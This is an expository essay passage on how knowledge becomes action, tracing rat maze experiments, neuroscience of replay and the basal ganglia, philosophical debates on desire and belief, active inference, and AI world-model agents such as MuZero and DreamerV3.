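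Experiments from 1995, ten years before this model, had already suggested another reason why practised rats keep pressing the lever. During extensive training, a rat gets more practice at pressing but also eats many more pellets while hungry. When experimenters separated the two, the extra pellets, not the extra practice, made the rats insensitive to a change in hunger. Eating more pellets while full made them sensitive again. Some apparent habits may therefore be goal-directed actions based on a value that is hard to revise.

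Brain damage gives stronger evidence for two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the upper, outer part of a large structure deep in the brain, remain sensitive to devaluation however much they practice. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, keep working for food they no longer want, even after only moderate training. Evidently, either system can run the behavior when the other is damaged.

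In Daw and colleagues' model, an animal chooses between planning and habit by comparing how uncertain each one is. This comparison requires no third system and no further planning, so it avoids the endless regress that can arise when a planner must decide how long to think. But Daw and colleagues did not show how neurons track or compare this uncertainty.

### Going to a place or making a turn

Goodman describes the plus-maze that Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish built, with four arms in the shape of a cross, to test whether rats rely on maps or habits. A rat that always starts from the south and finds food in the west arm could learn either to go west or to turn left. When it then starts from the north, it still goes west if it has learned the place, but turns left into the east arm if it has learned the turn.

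In their own version, they found that rats learned to go to a place much faster than they learned to make a particular turn, and concluded that going to a place was the simpler disposition. Hugh Blodgett and his colleague McCutchan then tested rats in plainer surroundings, with a single shiny disc as a landmark, and most of the rats repeated the turn. After a decade of conflicting experiments, the psychologist Frank Restle concluded that a rat uses whatever cues are relevant, and that it was fruitless to keep asking which kind of learner it is by nature. Tolman had allowed for some of this in 1948, when he wrote that he thought too much practice on one path, too few landmarks or very strong motivation could leave an animal with a narrow "strip-map" of little use from a new starting point.

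Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine*, used the maze to study which parts of the brain are responsible. They trained rats from one starting point, four runs a day for fourteen days. On days 8 and 16, they started the rats once from the opposite side. Three minutes before each of these runs, they injected either salt water or lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily inactivates brain tissue. The injection went into either the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, or the dorsolateral caudate nucleus, part of the striatum.

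| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Went to the place | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Repeated the turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the place | Went to the place |

As they practised, rats injected with salt water changed from going to the place to repeating the turn. Silencing the caudate nucleus on day 16 made them go to the place again, so they still knew where the food was but normally no longer acted on it. Tolman had inferred such unused knowledge from a sudden improvement after a meal, whereas Packard and McGaugh revealed it by silencing a competing brain region.

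An injection just before a test also avoids a problem with permanent damage. *Dorsal hippocampus function in learning and expressing a spatial discrimination* describes rats that explore a maze without food and later learn which of two neighboring arms contains it. Damage to the hippocampus impairs their choice, but this does not show whether they needed the hippocampus to explore, to learn about the food, or to use what they had learned. Packard and McGaugh's rats had working brains during their ordinary training, so the drug must have affected how they used their knowledge.

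On day 8, the rats with a silenced hippocampus still entered one arm or the other, but as a group they favored neither. A rat can therefore run down an arm without a working hippocampus. The hippocampus seems to influence only which arm the rat chooses, and the experiment cannot show how. The label "place learner" is based only on which arm a rat entered on a single run, so it does not show whether the rat planned a route or headed for something familiar on the wall.

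### Activity that runs ahead of the rat

A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when the animal is in a particular spot. By recording many of these cells, an experimenter can work out where a rat is. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* calls the discovery of place cells "stunning support" for Tolman, whose critics had complained that he inferred maps from flexible behavior and then used the maps to explain that behavior. Place cells let an experimenter examine part of the map without waiting to see where the rat goes.

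The cells sometimes represent a place other than the rat's current location. Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, recorded from the CA3 region of the hippocampus while rats made decisions in T-shaped mazes. At the decision point, the location the cells represented swept ahead of the rat, down one path and then the other. Tolman had suspected that rats looking back and forth at a junction were sampling the outcomes, and these sweeps are what we might expect if he was right. Dolan and Dayan add that hippocampal damage abolishes this looking back and forth, and that rats that do more of it learn better.

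Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that the alternation could be very regular. As a rat approached a fork, its hippocampus represented one path and then the other at eight cycles a second. The alternation was strongest just before the choice and happened while the rat was moving, so a rat does not have to stop at a junction for its brain to represent both paths.

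The hippocampus also produces longer sequences while a rat rests or pauses. These are called replay because they often retrace a path the rat has taken. In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster reported replay that anticipated where a rat would go next. Their rats searched for food in an open arena with 36 wells. On every other trip, the food was in the same "home" well, which changed daily. Before a rat set off for home, its place cells often represented a path from its location to the home well, and this path matched the rat's next route better than its last one. This happened even when the rat had not made that trip before. The rat could get such a path from a map but not from a list of trained movements.

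### Does this activity cause the choice?

The sequences leading to the home well that Pfeiffer and Foster recorded might produce the rat's decision to go there, or they might follow from a decision already made elsewhere in its brain. In the second case, they would be like a car's indicator light, which predicts a turn but does not steer the car. Pfeiffer and Foster observed the activity without changing it, so their results are compatible with both possibilities.

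Other evidence suggests that not every sweep is deliberation. Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths* reports that the rapid alternation studied by Kay and colleagues did not seem to control directly which path the rats chose. A signal that gives equal time to left and right could hardly do so by itself, because something else would have to respond differently to the two halves. In 2025, Abraham Vollan and his colleagues in Trondheim reported that sweeps alternate between left and right even when rats have no fork in front of them. Some sweeps extended into places the rats could not reach, and sweeps continued during dreaming sleep. The brain may sample its surroundings this way all the time and use the samples for decisions only occasionally.

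To test whether replay affects choice, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted it in 2012 in rats running a W-shaped maze. From the middle arm, the rats had to go to whichever outer arm they had not visited last. The experimenters used electrical pulses to disrupt the brief bursts of hippocampal activity in which replay occurs. The rats then made more mistakes when choosing an outer arm, but not when returning to the middle, which did not require them to remember their last visit. Replay therefore contributes something to this kind of choice, but the experiment does not show whether it helps the rat consider the next arm or only preserves the memory of the last one.

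In 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues produced place-cell activity artificially. Mice ran along a virtual corridor and licked at a certain location for a reward. When the experimenters used light to activate a few of the cells that represented this location, the mice tended to lick even though they were somewhere else. This is good evidence that place cells can influence behavior. But the mice did not have to compare two routes, and licking at one location was a thoroughly trained response. A follower of Guthrie could say that the experimenters had simply created the stimulus for that response inside the brain.

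A closer test of Tolman's idea would use a fork with equally good food on both sides. The experimenter would change which arm the sweep represented, without changing the rat's hunger or its knowledge of the maze, and see whether the rat turned differently. Even if it did, the result would leave open how the rat assigns value to what the sweep represents. A sweep into the left arm represents a place, and experiments on incentive learning show that an animal can represent an outcome correctly while giving it the wrong value.

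### Letting one movement through

A rat has to turn one way or the other. Many parts of an animal's brain can start a movement, but it has only one set of muscles, so it cannot run left, run right and stop to groom at the same time. In 1999, Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed that in vertebrates generally, the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum, choose between these competing movements.

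The basal ganglia make the selection by removing inhibition. Their output cells fire constantly, which inhibits the parts of the brain that would start each movement. Suppose a rat could run left or groom. Signals for each action reach separate cells in the striatum, and the stronger the signal, the more those cells suppress the output cells for that movement. If the signal for running left is stronger, the output cells stop inhibiting that movement, and the rat runs left. Meanwhile, the subthalamic nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia, excites the output cells broadly, which keeps grooming and all other movements inhibited.

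Redgrave and colleagues also explained why a central selector would be useful. If a hundred competing systems each had to inhibit all the others directly, they would need 9,900 connections. If each instead sent one connection to a central selector and received one back, they would need only 200.

Guthrie asked what gets a thoughtful rat moving. On this theory, a rat at rest has many movements ready, and it moves when the brain stops inhibiting one of them. Staying still requires continuous inhibition, so a rat buried in thought would be one in which no signal was strong enough to lift that inhibition. The theory also suggests how the brain might physically implement Hull's rule that the strongest tendency wins.

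Atallah, Lopez Paniagua and Rudy (2007) found that the ventral (lower) striatum of rats was critical for learning a skill, while the dorsal (upper) striatum was important for performing it but not for learning it. They call the dorsal part the actor and the ventral part the director. A rat whose dorsal striatum is not working may therefore learn what to do but fail to show it. Tolman drew the same distinction between learning and performance, and these results tie it to parts of the brain. The division is probably less neat than the names suggest, since other experiments implicate the dorsal striatum in forming habits.

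The account of selection is not settled either. In 2013, Guohong Cui and colleagues recorded from mice starting to move and found activity both in striatal cells thought to release movement and in those thought to suppress it. This can fit the theory if the first group releases the chosen movement while the second suppresses competing ones, but it rules out the simpler view that one group starts movement and the other stops it.

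*Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) argues that theories based on stored values explain much of the activity of dopamine neurons, which send signals to the basal ganglia, but don't fully explain how the brain controls action. The basal ganglia could select the strongest signal just as well if the signals came from habit. For a map to affect what the animal does, knowledge that the food is in the west arm, together with hunger, has to strengthen the signal for turning west.

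Brain scans offer some evidence of where value might influence people's choice of action. In a study that Dolan and Dayan describe, Valentin and colleagues taught people to perform two actions, each for a different food, and then let them eat one of the foods until they wanted no more. Afterward, people chose the action for that food less often, and activity linked to that action was lower in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. The scans cannot show that the lower activity caused the change in choices, and the people were choosing between foods rather than routes.

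The connection between the map and the strength of the signal is therefore the least certain part of the chain. Hippocampal activity can represent a path, and the basal ganglia can help release a turn. Separate experiments, mostly with levers, show that the current value of an outcome can affect an action. None of these experiments traces a single choice from a sweep down the west arm, through a judgment that the food there is worth having, to a stronger signal for turning west. Releasing the turn also doesn't explain how the rat makes it, because circuits in the brainstem and spinal cord still have to coordinate its legs.

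## Does choosing have to be separate from knowing?

Outcome devaluation experiments show that wanting and knowing can vary separately in rats. The claim that knowledge alone could never move anything to act is stronger, because it covers every possible creature, including one that knows what is good. Philosophers have argued about this claim since David Hume wrote in 1739 that reason "is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions".

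### Two directions of fit

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man can use a list of groceries to decide what to buy, or to record what he has bought. Suppose butter is on the list but not in the bag. If the list is for shopping, the mistake is in the bag and he should go back for butter, but if it is a record, the mistake is in the list and he should cross butter out.

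Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A belief is like the inventory, because if it doesn't match the world, the believer should change the belief. With a desire, as with the shopping list, a mismatch is a reason to change the world instead. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, describe the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that explaining an action takes both a belief and a desire, that desires do not reduce to beliefs, and that only desires can move anyone to act.

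The list's direction of fit depends on what the man does with it, not on the words written on it. Likewise, the number 10 that a planner stores for food works as a desire only because the planner's choice rule sends the rat toward high numbers. If the rule picked the lowest number, the same 10 would work as an aversion.

In 1987 Michael Smith turned the metaphor into an argument that every action involves a desire. Anyone who has a reason that moves him to act has a goal. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit, and to be in such a state is to desire something.

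The last step is close to a definition. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* points out that philosophers often use "desire" for any mental state that motivates. In that sense nobody can act without a desire, but some beliefs might be desires too. Law's *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* argues that the direction-of-fit metaphor has no bearing on the Humean claim.

### When a belief seems to be enough

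A woman has promised to visit a friend in hospital. She is tired and would much rather stay at home, but she believes she ought to go, and she goes. Hume's opponents say that the belief moved her. A Humean will answer that she must have wanted to keep her promise. The opponents can then ask what evidence there is for this want apart from her going. Tolman's expectancy had the same weakness when he defined it by the rat's run, because the run was then the only evidence for it.

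Some of these opponents hold that her state of mind is both a belief and a desire, which they call a "besire". Smith thought this incoherent, because a single state cannot both have to fit the world and require the world to fit it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reply that the two requirements apply to different things. A person who believes that racism is wrong should give up the belief if it turns out to be false. The belief also moves her to reduce the amount of racism in the world, which is a different matter from whether racism is wrong. On this reply, Smith's only remaining objection to besires is that a theory can do without them.

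Humeans have better evidence in people who believe they ought to do something but don't do it. Someone with severe depression may be as sure as ever that she ought to visit her friend, and still stay in bed. If two people share this belief and only one acts, something besides the belief seems to make the difference. Hume's opponents can reply that the belief moves anyone who is thinking clearly, and that depression blocks its effect.

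Neil Sinhababu defends a version of the Humean theory that is harder to make true by definition. He claims that the only mental states required for action are a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. He adds that reasoning can change what a person desires only if it starts from something she already desires. To refute the second claim, an opponent would have to find someone who reasons from beliefs alone to an entirely new desire. The woman on her way to the hospital would be an example only if she had never before cared about keeping promises or about her friend.

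### Lewis's proof

David Lewis thought that he could refute one opponent of Hume with arithmetic. The opponent holds that a rational person wants something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain the argument, which Lewis published in 1988 and simplified in 1996. Let V(A) be how much she wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let C(G) be how probable she thinks it is that A is good. The thesis, which Lewis called Desire-as-Belief, is then:

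V(A) = C(G)

Suppose that the woman is not sure whether she will visit her friend, or whether it would be good to. She might divide her confidence like this:

| | Visiting is good | Visiting is not good |
|---|---|---|
| She visits | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| She stays at home | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Her confidence that visiting is good is 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.6, so by the thesis she wants to visit to degree 0.6. She now gets evidence that rules out the bottom right-hand case. The probabilities of the other three cases add up to 0.8, and when she rescales them to add up to 1, her confidence that visiting is good rises to 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. Her desire to visit must therefore also be 0.75.

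Next she becomes certain that she will visit. Only the top row remains, and in that row visiting is good with probability 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. According to the thesis, her desire has fallen from 0.75 to 0.6. But Lewis assumed that learning that something is true does not change how much one wants it. In the decision theory he used, V(A) is an average over the ways A could come true, each weighted by its probability given A, and learning A does not change those weights. So her desire would have to both fall and stay the same, which is impossible. Lewis concluded that no rational person could satisfy the thesis and still learn from evidence.

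Hájek and Pettit accept the proof but think that Hume's opponents can get around it. Lewis's proof uses one fixed proposition, G, throughout. If the right act is whichever one looks best on the woman's evidence, then what makes visiting right changes with her evidence, and a new proposition replaces G. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, because for any degree of desire one can find some proposition with a matching probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories of ethics make rightness depend on the agent's state of mind.

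Others reject the assumption that learning A leaves the desire for A unchanged. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that this assumption contradicts the standard form of the decision theory Lewis relied on. In that form, a proposition that is already certain has a desirability of zero because it is no longer news, so the woman's V(A) must change when she becomes sure that she will go. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, also calls Lewis's argument unsound. Even without the disputed assumption, however, the 2015 paper refutes every version of the thesis on which things are simply good or not good.

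Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, offers a thesis consistent with decision theory: a rational person wants something to the degree that she expects it to be good. If a visit has a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and otherwise does none, she should want it to degree 6. Both Hume's followers and his opponents can accept this, because the match could hold whether she wants the visit because it is good or counts it as good because she wants it.

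Lewis's arithmetic therefore leaves open whether a belief about goodness can move anyone. The question hardly matters for a rat in a maze, because Hume's opponents claim this power for beliefs about what is good or required, and a map of the corridors contains no such beliefs. On either view, then, a map alone cannot move the rat, though nobody has proved that the same is true of all knowledge.

### A tortoise in the kitchen

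Even if the map does include a note on what is good and a rule for what to do about it, Gilbert Ryle showed in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) why this would not be enough. He attacked the doctrine, which he called the intellectualist legend, that to act intelligently a person must first consider the right rule or proposition. But people can also consider a proposition well or badly. A chess player, for example, can recall a sound principle when it doesn't apply. If her move is intelligent only because of an earlier act of thinking, that act must have been intelligent too, so she needed a still earlier one to guide it. She could never "break into the circle", as Ryle put it, and make a move.

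Lewis Carroll had told a similar story about logic in 1895. Achilles gives the Tortoise two premises from Euclid, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The Tortoise accepts both premises but does not yet accept the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. He asks Achilles to write down a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise accepts this as well, but says he now needs a fourth premise to connect the three with the conclusion. Months later, Achilles is still writing down premises.

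Simon Blackburn applied the story to action in 1995. In the kitchen example, a practical tortoise believes that there is bread in the kitchen, but he stays in his chair. Someone tells him that bread would be good for him, and he agrees. When someone adds that a person who believes these two things ought to go to the kitchen, he accepts that as a third belief and still does not go.

Giving the tortoise a fourth opinion, "I want bread," would not help. He could agree that he wants bread, as a man might accept his doctor's account of his unconscious wishes, and stay in his chair. A Humean who treats a desire as one more premise therefore faces the same regress as anyone else. To get up, the tortoise must have a disposition, built in or trained, to go when he is in certain states. This disposition might respond to hunger together with a belief about bread, as Humeans think, or to the belief that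 he ought to eat, and the regress does not favor either view.

Guthrie's objection to Tolman differs from Ryle's regress, though some accounts present it as a version of that argument. Guthrie wrote fourteen years before Ryle's book, and he was asking for a prediction. A psychologist needs something like MacCorquodale and Meehl's activation postulate to work out what the rat will do, but the rat does not have to know the postulate. The postulate only has to be true of the rat. If the rat had to look it up before each turn, it would also need a rule for applying it, then a rule for applying that rule, and so on without end, as in Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the tortoise.

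For the same reason, the regress doesn't refute cognitive-map theory. It refutes the view that every intelligent act requires an earlier act of consulting something. A rat can consult its map at a fork, as long as it doesn't need a second map to read the first and goes left without further consultation when the map favors left. Ryle himself counted theorizing as one practice among others.

### Describing and directing at once

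Millikan doubts that all animals have beliefs and desires to combine. When a hen finds food, she calls, and her chicks come running. The call indicates that there is food where she is, since it works only if that is true. It also directs the chicks to come and eat. Millikan assumes that the call directly makes a chick run, without the chick first inferring that it should run from a belief that there is food over there and a desire to eat. She names such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal with a head at each end in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

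She also gives the example of honey bees, which dance to tell other bees in the hive where there is nectar. There is evidence that a bee has a map in its head and that the dance makes it mark the nectar's location on this map. If a bee only ever uses such a mark to fly to that location, Millikan counts the mark itself as a pushmi-pullyu representation, which both represents where the nectar is and directs the bee there.

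Yet she mentions in a note that bees do not respond to a dance that indicates nectar where they have previously found a large body of water. If so, a bee can receive the signal and stay in the hive, and what it already knows about the area helps determine whether it goes. The response to the hen's call was also selected, in this case by natural selection, over many generations in which chicks that ran to the call ate better than chicks that did not.

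Millikan would not object to this. She claims only that such representations are more primitive than separate beliefs and desires, and she thinks an animal needs more advanced equipment to store information it has no immediate use for. This description fits the rats in the latent-learning experiment. By her account, an animal must combine such knowledge with a goal before it can use it. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that theories like hers imply that every representation both describes and directs. If he is right, she can no longer distinguish the hen's call from a stored fact on that basis, but the rats would still have gone for days without acting on what they had learned.

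People may have a more sophisticated version. Millikan suggests that an intention both directs a person to act and describes her future, so that she can plan around it. A woman who intends to be in Paris on Friday will not accept a dinner invitation in London that evening. Her intention connects thought to action well, but she has it only because she has already chosen to go to Paris.

### The idea that starts the movement

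In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James denied that a movement needs any special push. On his ideomotor theory, thinking of a movement already begins it, and the movement follows unless another idea holds it back. In his best-known illustration, a man lies in bed for an hour on a freezing morning, in a room without a fire, telling himself that he must get up. At some point he forgets about the cold, the idea of getting up meets no opposition, and he finds that he is up, without any struggle or decision.

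On this theory, as on the one about the basal ganglia, stillness rather than movement needs explaining. Later research gives James some support. Millikan cites evidence from the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod that imagining a movement uses partly the same area of the brain as making it. Jeannerod suggested that people imagine an action without performing it by inhibiting the usual connections to the motor pathways.

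James's theory does away with a separate act of will, but it still needs something to determine which idea wins. The man in bed has the idea of getting up and the idea of staying warm, and the theory predicts nothing until we know which will hold his mind. James thought attention decides this, and that the whole effort of will consists in keeping a difficult idea in mind until it prevails. Choosing a movement then becomes choosing what to attend to, and a want or an interest is a natural explanation of why one object holds a person's attention and another does not.

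The ideas in question are also ideas of movements, but the thought of the food box, like Miller and colleagues' Image of it, does not include the first turn. When activity in a rat's hippocampus represents one arm of a fork and then the other, the rat does not run down each arm in turn. Either these representations are not the kind that start movements, or something stops them from doing so, and in both cases a further step determines where the rat goes.

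### Choosing in the act of seeing

The psychologist James Gibson held that animals see the world as full of things to do, such as gaps to pass through and objects to grasp. He called these opportunities affordances. Tolman had much the same idea before him. Matsui and Yanagawa quote him as saying that a sight brings with it a proposition such as "this chair, if sat on, will lead to rest". But that proposition is conditional, so a man can see that the chair would give him rest and still remain standing.

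Cisek (2007), in *Cortical mechanisms of action selection*, proposed how a brain could get from many such opportunities to one movement. According to his affordance competition hypothesis, the brain prepares several possible actions at once, and they compete while it is still working out the details of each. Cisek and Kalaska (2010), in *Neural Mechanisms for Interacting with a World Full of Action Choices*, contrast this with the usual picture, in which the brain first perceives, then thinks, and then acts. They accept that the usual picture suits someone answering an email, but doubt that it suits an animal moving through its surroundings, which is the kind of behavior brains evolved to control.

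Their evidence comes mostly from recordings in monkeys. When a monkey searches a display for a target, cells in an area that controls eye movements respond first to everything conspicuous, then only to the target the monkey has selected. Decisions about where to look also show up in the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure only two connections away from the neurons that move the eyes. In several areas, the same cells reflect both the direction of a possible movement and the payoff the monkey can expect from it. If a separate system made the decision and passed it on to the motor system, these cells should receive only the result.

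Experiments on people fit the hypothesis without proving it. In *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions*, participants took longer to start a reach when they had to choose between two targets than when they had only one, but they were better at stopping it. Competition would explain both findings, because two half-prepared actions that weaken each other are slow to start and easy to cancel. Flanagan Lab's *Decision-making in action*, which calls the hypothesis influential but "largely untested", describes people who aim between two targets when they must begin to reach before they know which is the right one. They could be averaging two plans, or following a single plan to keep the later correction as small as possible.

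Cisek and Kalaska argue that selection occurs, but not in a separate stage or place. They describe specifying actions and selecting among them as simultaneous processes, and they look in the prefrontal cortex and in regions beneath the cortex, such as the basal ganglia, for the signals that favor one action. But an experimenter can double the juice for a leftward movement without moving the target, so payoff and direction remain different facts even if a single cell responds to both. A theory that left out the payoff would not predict which way the monkey looks.

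The monkey can also see its options. The hypothesis explains how a rat at a junction might turn left while still preparing to turn right. But to explain why food beyond the next three corners should strengthen the left turn, the hypothesis needs a value that doesn't come from seeing the junction.

### Predictions that make themselves true

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference is the boldest attempt to explain action without desires. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals its senses will send and tries to reduce the difference between prediction and signal, either by revising the prediction or by changing the signal. To raise an arm from a table, the brain predicts the sensations of an arm that is already up. This prediction serves as the command, because reflexes move the arm until its sensations match the prediction.

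Critics replied that if an animal only wanted its predictions to come true, it could shut itself in a dark, silent room, predict darkness and silence, and never be wrong again. This is the dark room objection, and Junker and colleagues distinguish two versions of the theory that deal with it differently.

In the first, the animal has optimistic predictions that it will not give up, such as a full stomach. As it gets hungry in the dark room, that prediction fails, and since the animal won't revise it, it has to go out and eat. *Desire and motivation in predictive processing* calls such predictions "first priors" and says that feeling helps determine how much weight each prediction gets from moment to moment. The philosopher Andy Clark likewise argues that desires are just predictions of various kinds, and that the more weight a prediction has, the more it motivates.

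But a prediction that the animal keeps despite all the evidence, and fulfills by changing the world, works like a desire. Colin Klein raised a further problem about learning. Suppose a woman drinks because she predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water." She must keep this prediction through long periods of thirst without water, or she would conclude that she is someone who goes thirsty. Yet she must drop it at once when she hears that the water is contaminated. She could build that exception into the prediction, but then she would need one for every other reason not to drink. A Humean only has to say that she no longer wants that water.

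Ties are another problem. Suppose a donkey stands between two equally good bales of hay, and its predictions of eating each have the same weight. Junker and colleagues argue that nothing in this version of the theory could make it choose. One of their reviewers suggested random noise, and they answered that with noise the bales would no longer be equal. That answer is too strict for a theory of animals. Hull let his response tendencies fluctuate to break such ties, and similar fluctuations in the donkey's predictions would lead it to choose a bale.

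The second version, which dates from 2015, adds planning. The agent considers several policies, here meaning courses of action, and gives each a score called expected free energy, which it tries to keep low:

expected free energy = expected ambiguity + risk

Ambiguity is lower for a policy that should leave the agent less uncertain. Risk measures how far the outcomes it predicts under a policy depart from the outcomes it prefers. Formally, with Q(o) for the predicted probability of an outcome o and P(o) for its probability in the agent's preferences:

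risk = Σₒ Q(o) ln [Q(o) / P(o)]

Suppose an agent in the dark room is sure to find no food if it stays, and has an even chance of food if it leaves. Both policies are equally ambiguous. The agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to food and 0.1 to no food. The risk of staying is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 and the risk of leaving is 0.51, so it leaves. If we reverse the preferences, as for an agent that has badly overeaten, the risk of staying is 0.11 and the risk of leaving is still 0.51, so it stays. Its beliefs about the room and the world outside are the same in both cases.

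The hungry rat and the thirsty rat differed in the same way: they had the same map but different reward functions. Junker and colleagues point out that programs of this kind store beliefs about the environment in two tables, called A and B, and preferences in a third, called C. They imagine an agent that prefers to see red but finds only blue wherever it goes. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. In their view, an agent that can do this has desires, whatever its designers call them.

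Defenders of active inference call the agent's preferences beliefs. A textbook by Thomas Parr and colleagues, which Junker and colleagues quote, describes them as beliefs about what the agent will do and encounter, and adds that this "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief". They are right mathematically, since P(o) is a probability distribution like any other. But if P(o) were a belief in the ordinary sense, the agent in the blue world should have revised it.

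In 2021, Noor Sajid and colleagues let simulated agents learn their preferences the way they learned everything else, by counting what they observed. In an environment where they ran into obstacles more often than they reached the goal, the agents came to prefer the obstacles.

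## What does an AI world model need before it can act?

Programs built on active inference store beliefs about the environment separately from preferences. Most engineers who build agents around a learned predictor make a similar division, whatever theory of the mind they hold. They call the predictor a world model. It predicts what comes next, given a situation and usually an action.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, write that an agent able to predict the results of its actions can "simply select the best action that suits its goal". Guthrie would have objected to "simply", because the agent also needs a goal, a way to score each predicted outcome against that goal, and a procedure for comparing actions, and none of these is a prediction. Engineers cannot leave them implicit, because a program without them does nothing. We can therefore ask of any working design what predicts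 the outcomes, what supplies the values and what chooses the action.

### A large model with a small controller

Ha and Schmidhuber built an agent for a driving game that rewards covering a randomly generated track quickly. They trained its three parts separately. A vision network with about 4.3 million parameters (adjustable numbers) compresses each image of the track into 32 numbers. A memory network with about 420,000 parameters predicts the next 32 numbers from the present ones, the car's action and a running summary of what has happened so far. These two networks are the world model. The third part, the controller, has only 867 parameters. It sets the steering, accelerator and brake using weighted sums of the 32 numbers and the memory network's summary.

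The two large networks learned from 10,000 drives in which the car acted at random. They never received the score, so their training was much like the days Tolman's rats spent in a maze without food. Only the controller was trained using the score. An evolutionary procedure tested many versions of it and produced new versions resembling those that earned more points.

An agent had to average 900 points over 100 drives to count as solving the game. With the whole world model, the car averaged 906. With the vision network alone, it averaged 632, wobbled, and missed the sharper corners, and a somewhat larger controller raised that only to 788. Prediction therefore improved the driving a great deal, but the other 4.8 million parameters could not steer the car without the controller.

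The finished car never imagines a left turn and a right turn and picks the better one, so those sizes don't show that choosing is the easy part. Ha and Schmidhuber liken it to a racing driver who acts on instinct. All the comparing happened during training, between controllers rather than between turns, and the values came from the people who wrote the game's scoring rule.

### Searching before each move

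MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, compares its options before each move. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without anyone programming the rules into its model. One network turns the current position into an internal state. A second uses that state and an imagined move to predict the next state and any immediate reward. A third estimates how well the game is likely to go from a given state and which moves look promising.

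Before each move in a board game, MuZero runs 800 simulations. Each simulation follows imagined moves from the current position until it reaches a state that MuZero has not yet examined. Instead of playing on to the end, MuZero estimates the value of that state and adds the estimate to the running averages of all the moves that led there. At every fork along the way, it follows the move with the highest total of roughly this form:

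Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the move so far, and P is how promising the network rated it beforehand. N is the number of simulations that have passed through this fork, n is the number that took this move, and c is a constant. The second term is large for promising moves that the search has hardly tried.

Suppose two moves look equally promising, so P is 0.5 for each, and c is 1.25. After 16 simulations, MuZero has tried move A twelve times, with an average result of 0.6, and move B four times, with an average of 0.5. Move A scores 0.6 + 0.19, or 0.79, and move B scores 0.5 + 0.5, or 1.0. The next simulation therefore tries B, even though A has the higher average. When the simulations run out, MuZero generally plays the move it has tried most often. The programmers fixed the number of simulations in advance, so the program doesn't have to calculate when to stop.

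MuZero's model also differs from the driving agent's in what it learns. DeepMind trained it to predict only rewards, final results and good moves, not what the board or screen will look like. The model therefore doesn't have to learn details that don't affect winning. But MuZero could hardly learn as Tolman's unfed rats did, because its model would have almost nothing to learn if every game ended with a score of zero.

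### Practising in imagination

The Dreamer agents practice inside their world model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that they merge Ha and Schmidhuber's vision and memory networks into one model that is trained as a whole. In DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, the model also predicts the reward at each step and whether the episode will end.

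DreamerV3 trains two further networks on these predictions. The actor is a policy, a rule that gives a probability for each action in every situation. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. Training starts from a situation the agent has actually met. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the result, and the two repeat this for about fifteen imagined steps. The critic then estimates the reward beyond the last step. Training makes the actor more likely to repeat imagined actions that led to more reward than the critic estimated, and it also corrects the critic's estimates. When the agent acts in its actual environment, the actor chooses actions without any search.

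*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes three stages in training the newer Dreamer 4. Its designers first train the world model on videos and the actions that go with them, which gives them a predictor with no task. They then add a policy and a reward model, and finally improve the policy by letting it practise inside the predictor.

### A separate place for costs

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design for an autonomous agent that gives each of these jobs its own module. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and a world model predicts how that state will change. A cost module assigns any state, real or predicted, a single number for how bad it is. One part of this module, fixed by the designer, plays the role of pain or hunger, and the other learns to predict future costs. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions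 and adjusts it to minimize the predicted cost. The actor can also respond without using the world model when speed matters or the task is familiar.

The diagram in LeCun's paper has a labelled box for everything Guthrie found missing from Tolman's theory. But Tolman also had a symbol for the missing step, and LeCun's paper proposes a design without presenting a working agent. The diagram labels the cost, but the designer still has to decide what goes into its fixed part.

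LeCun wanted the world model to be a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a compressed description of the next scene rather than the picture itself. A JEPA can learn to predict where a moving ball will be while ignoring the position of each leaf on a tree. According to *VJEPA* (2026), LeCun also wanted such predictions at several levels and timescales, and planning that did not depend on an explicit model of reward.

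### One planning step, worked through

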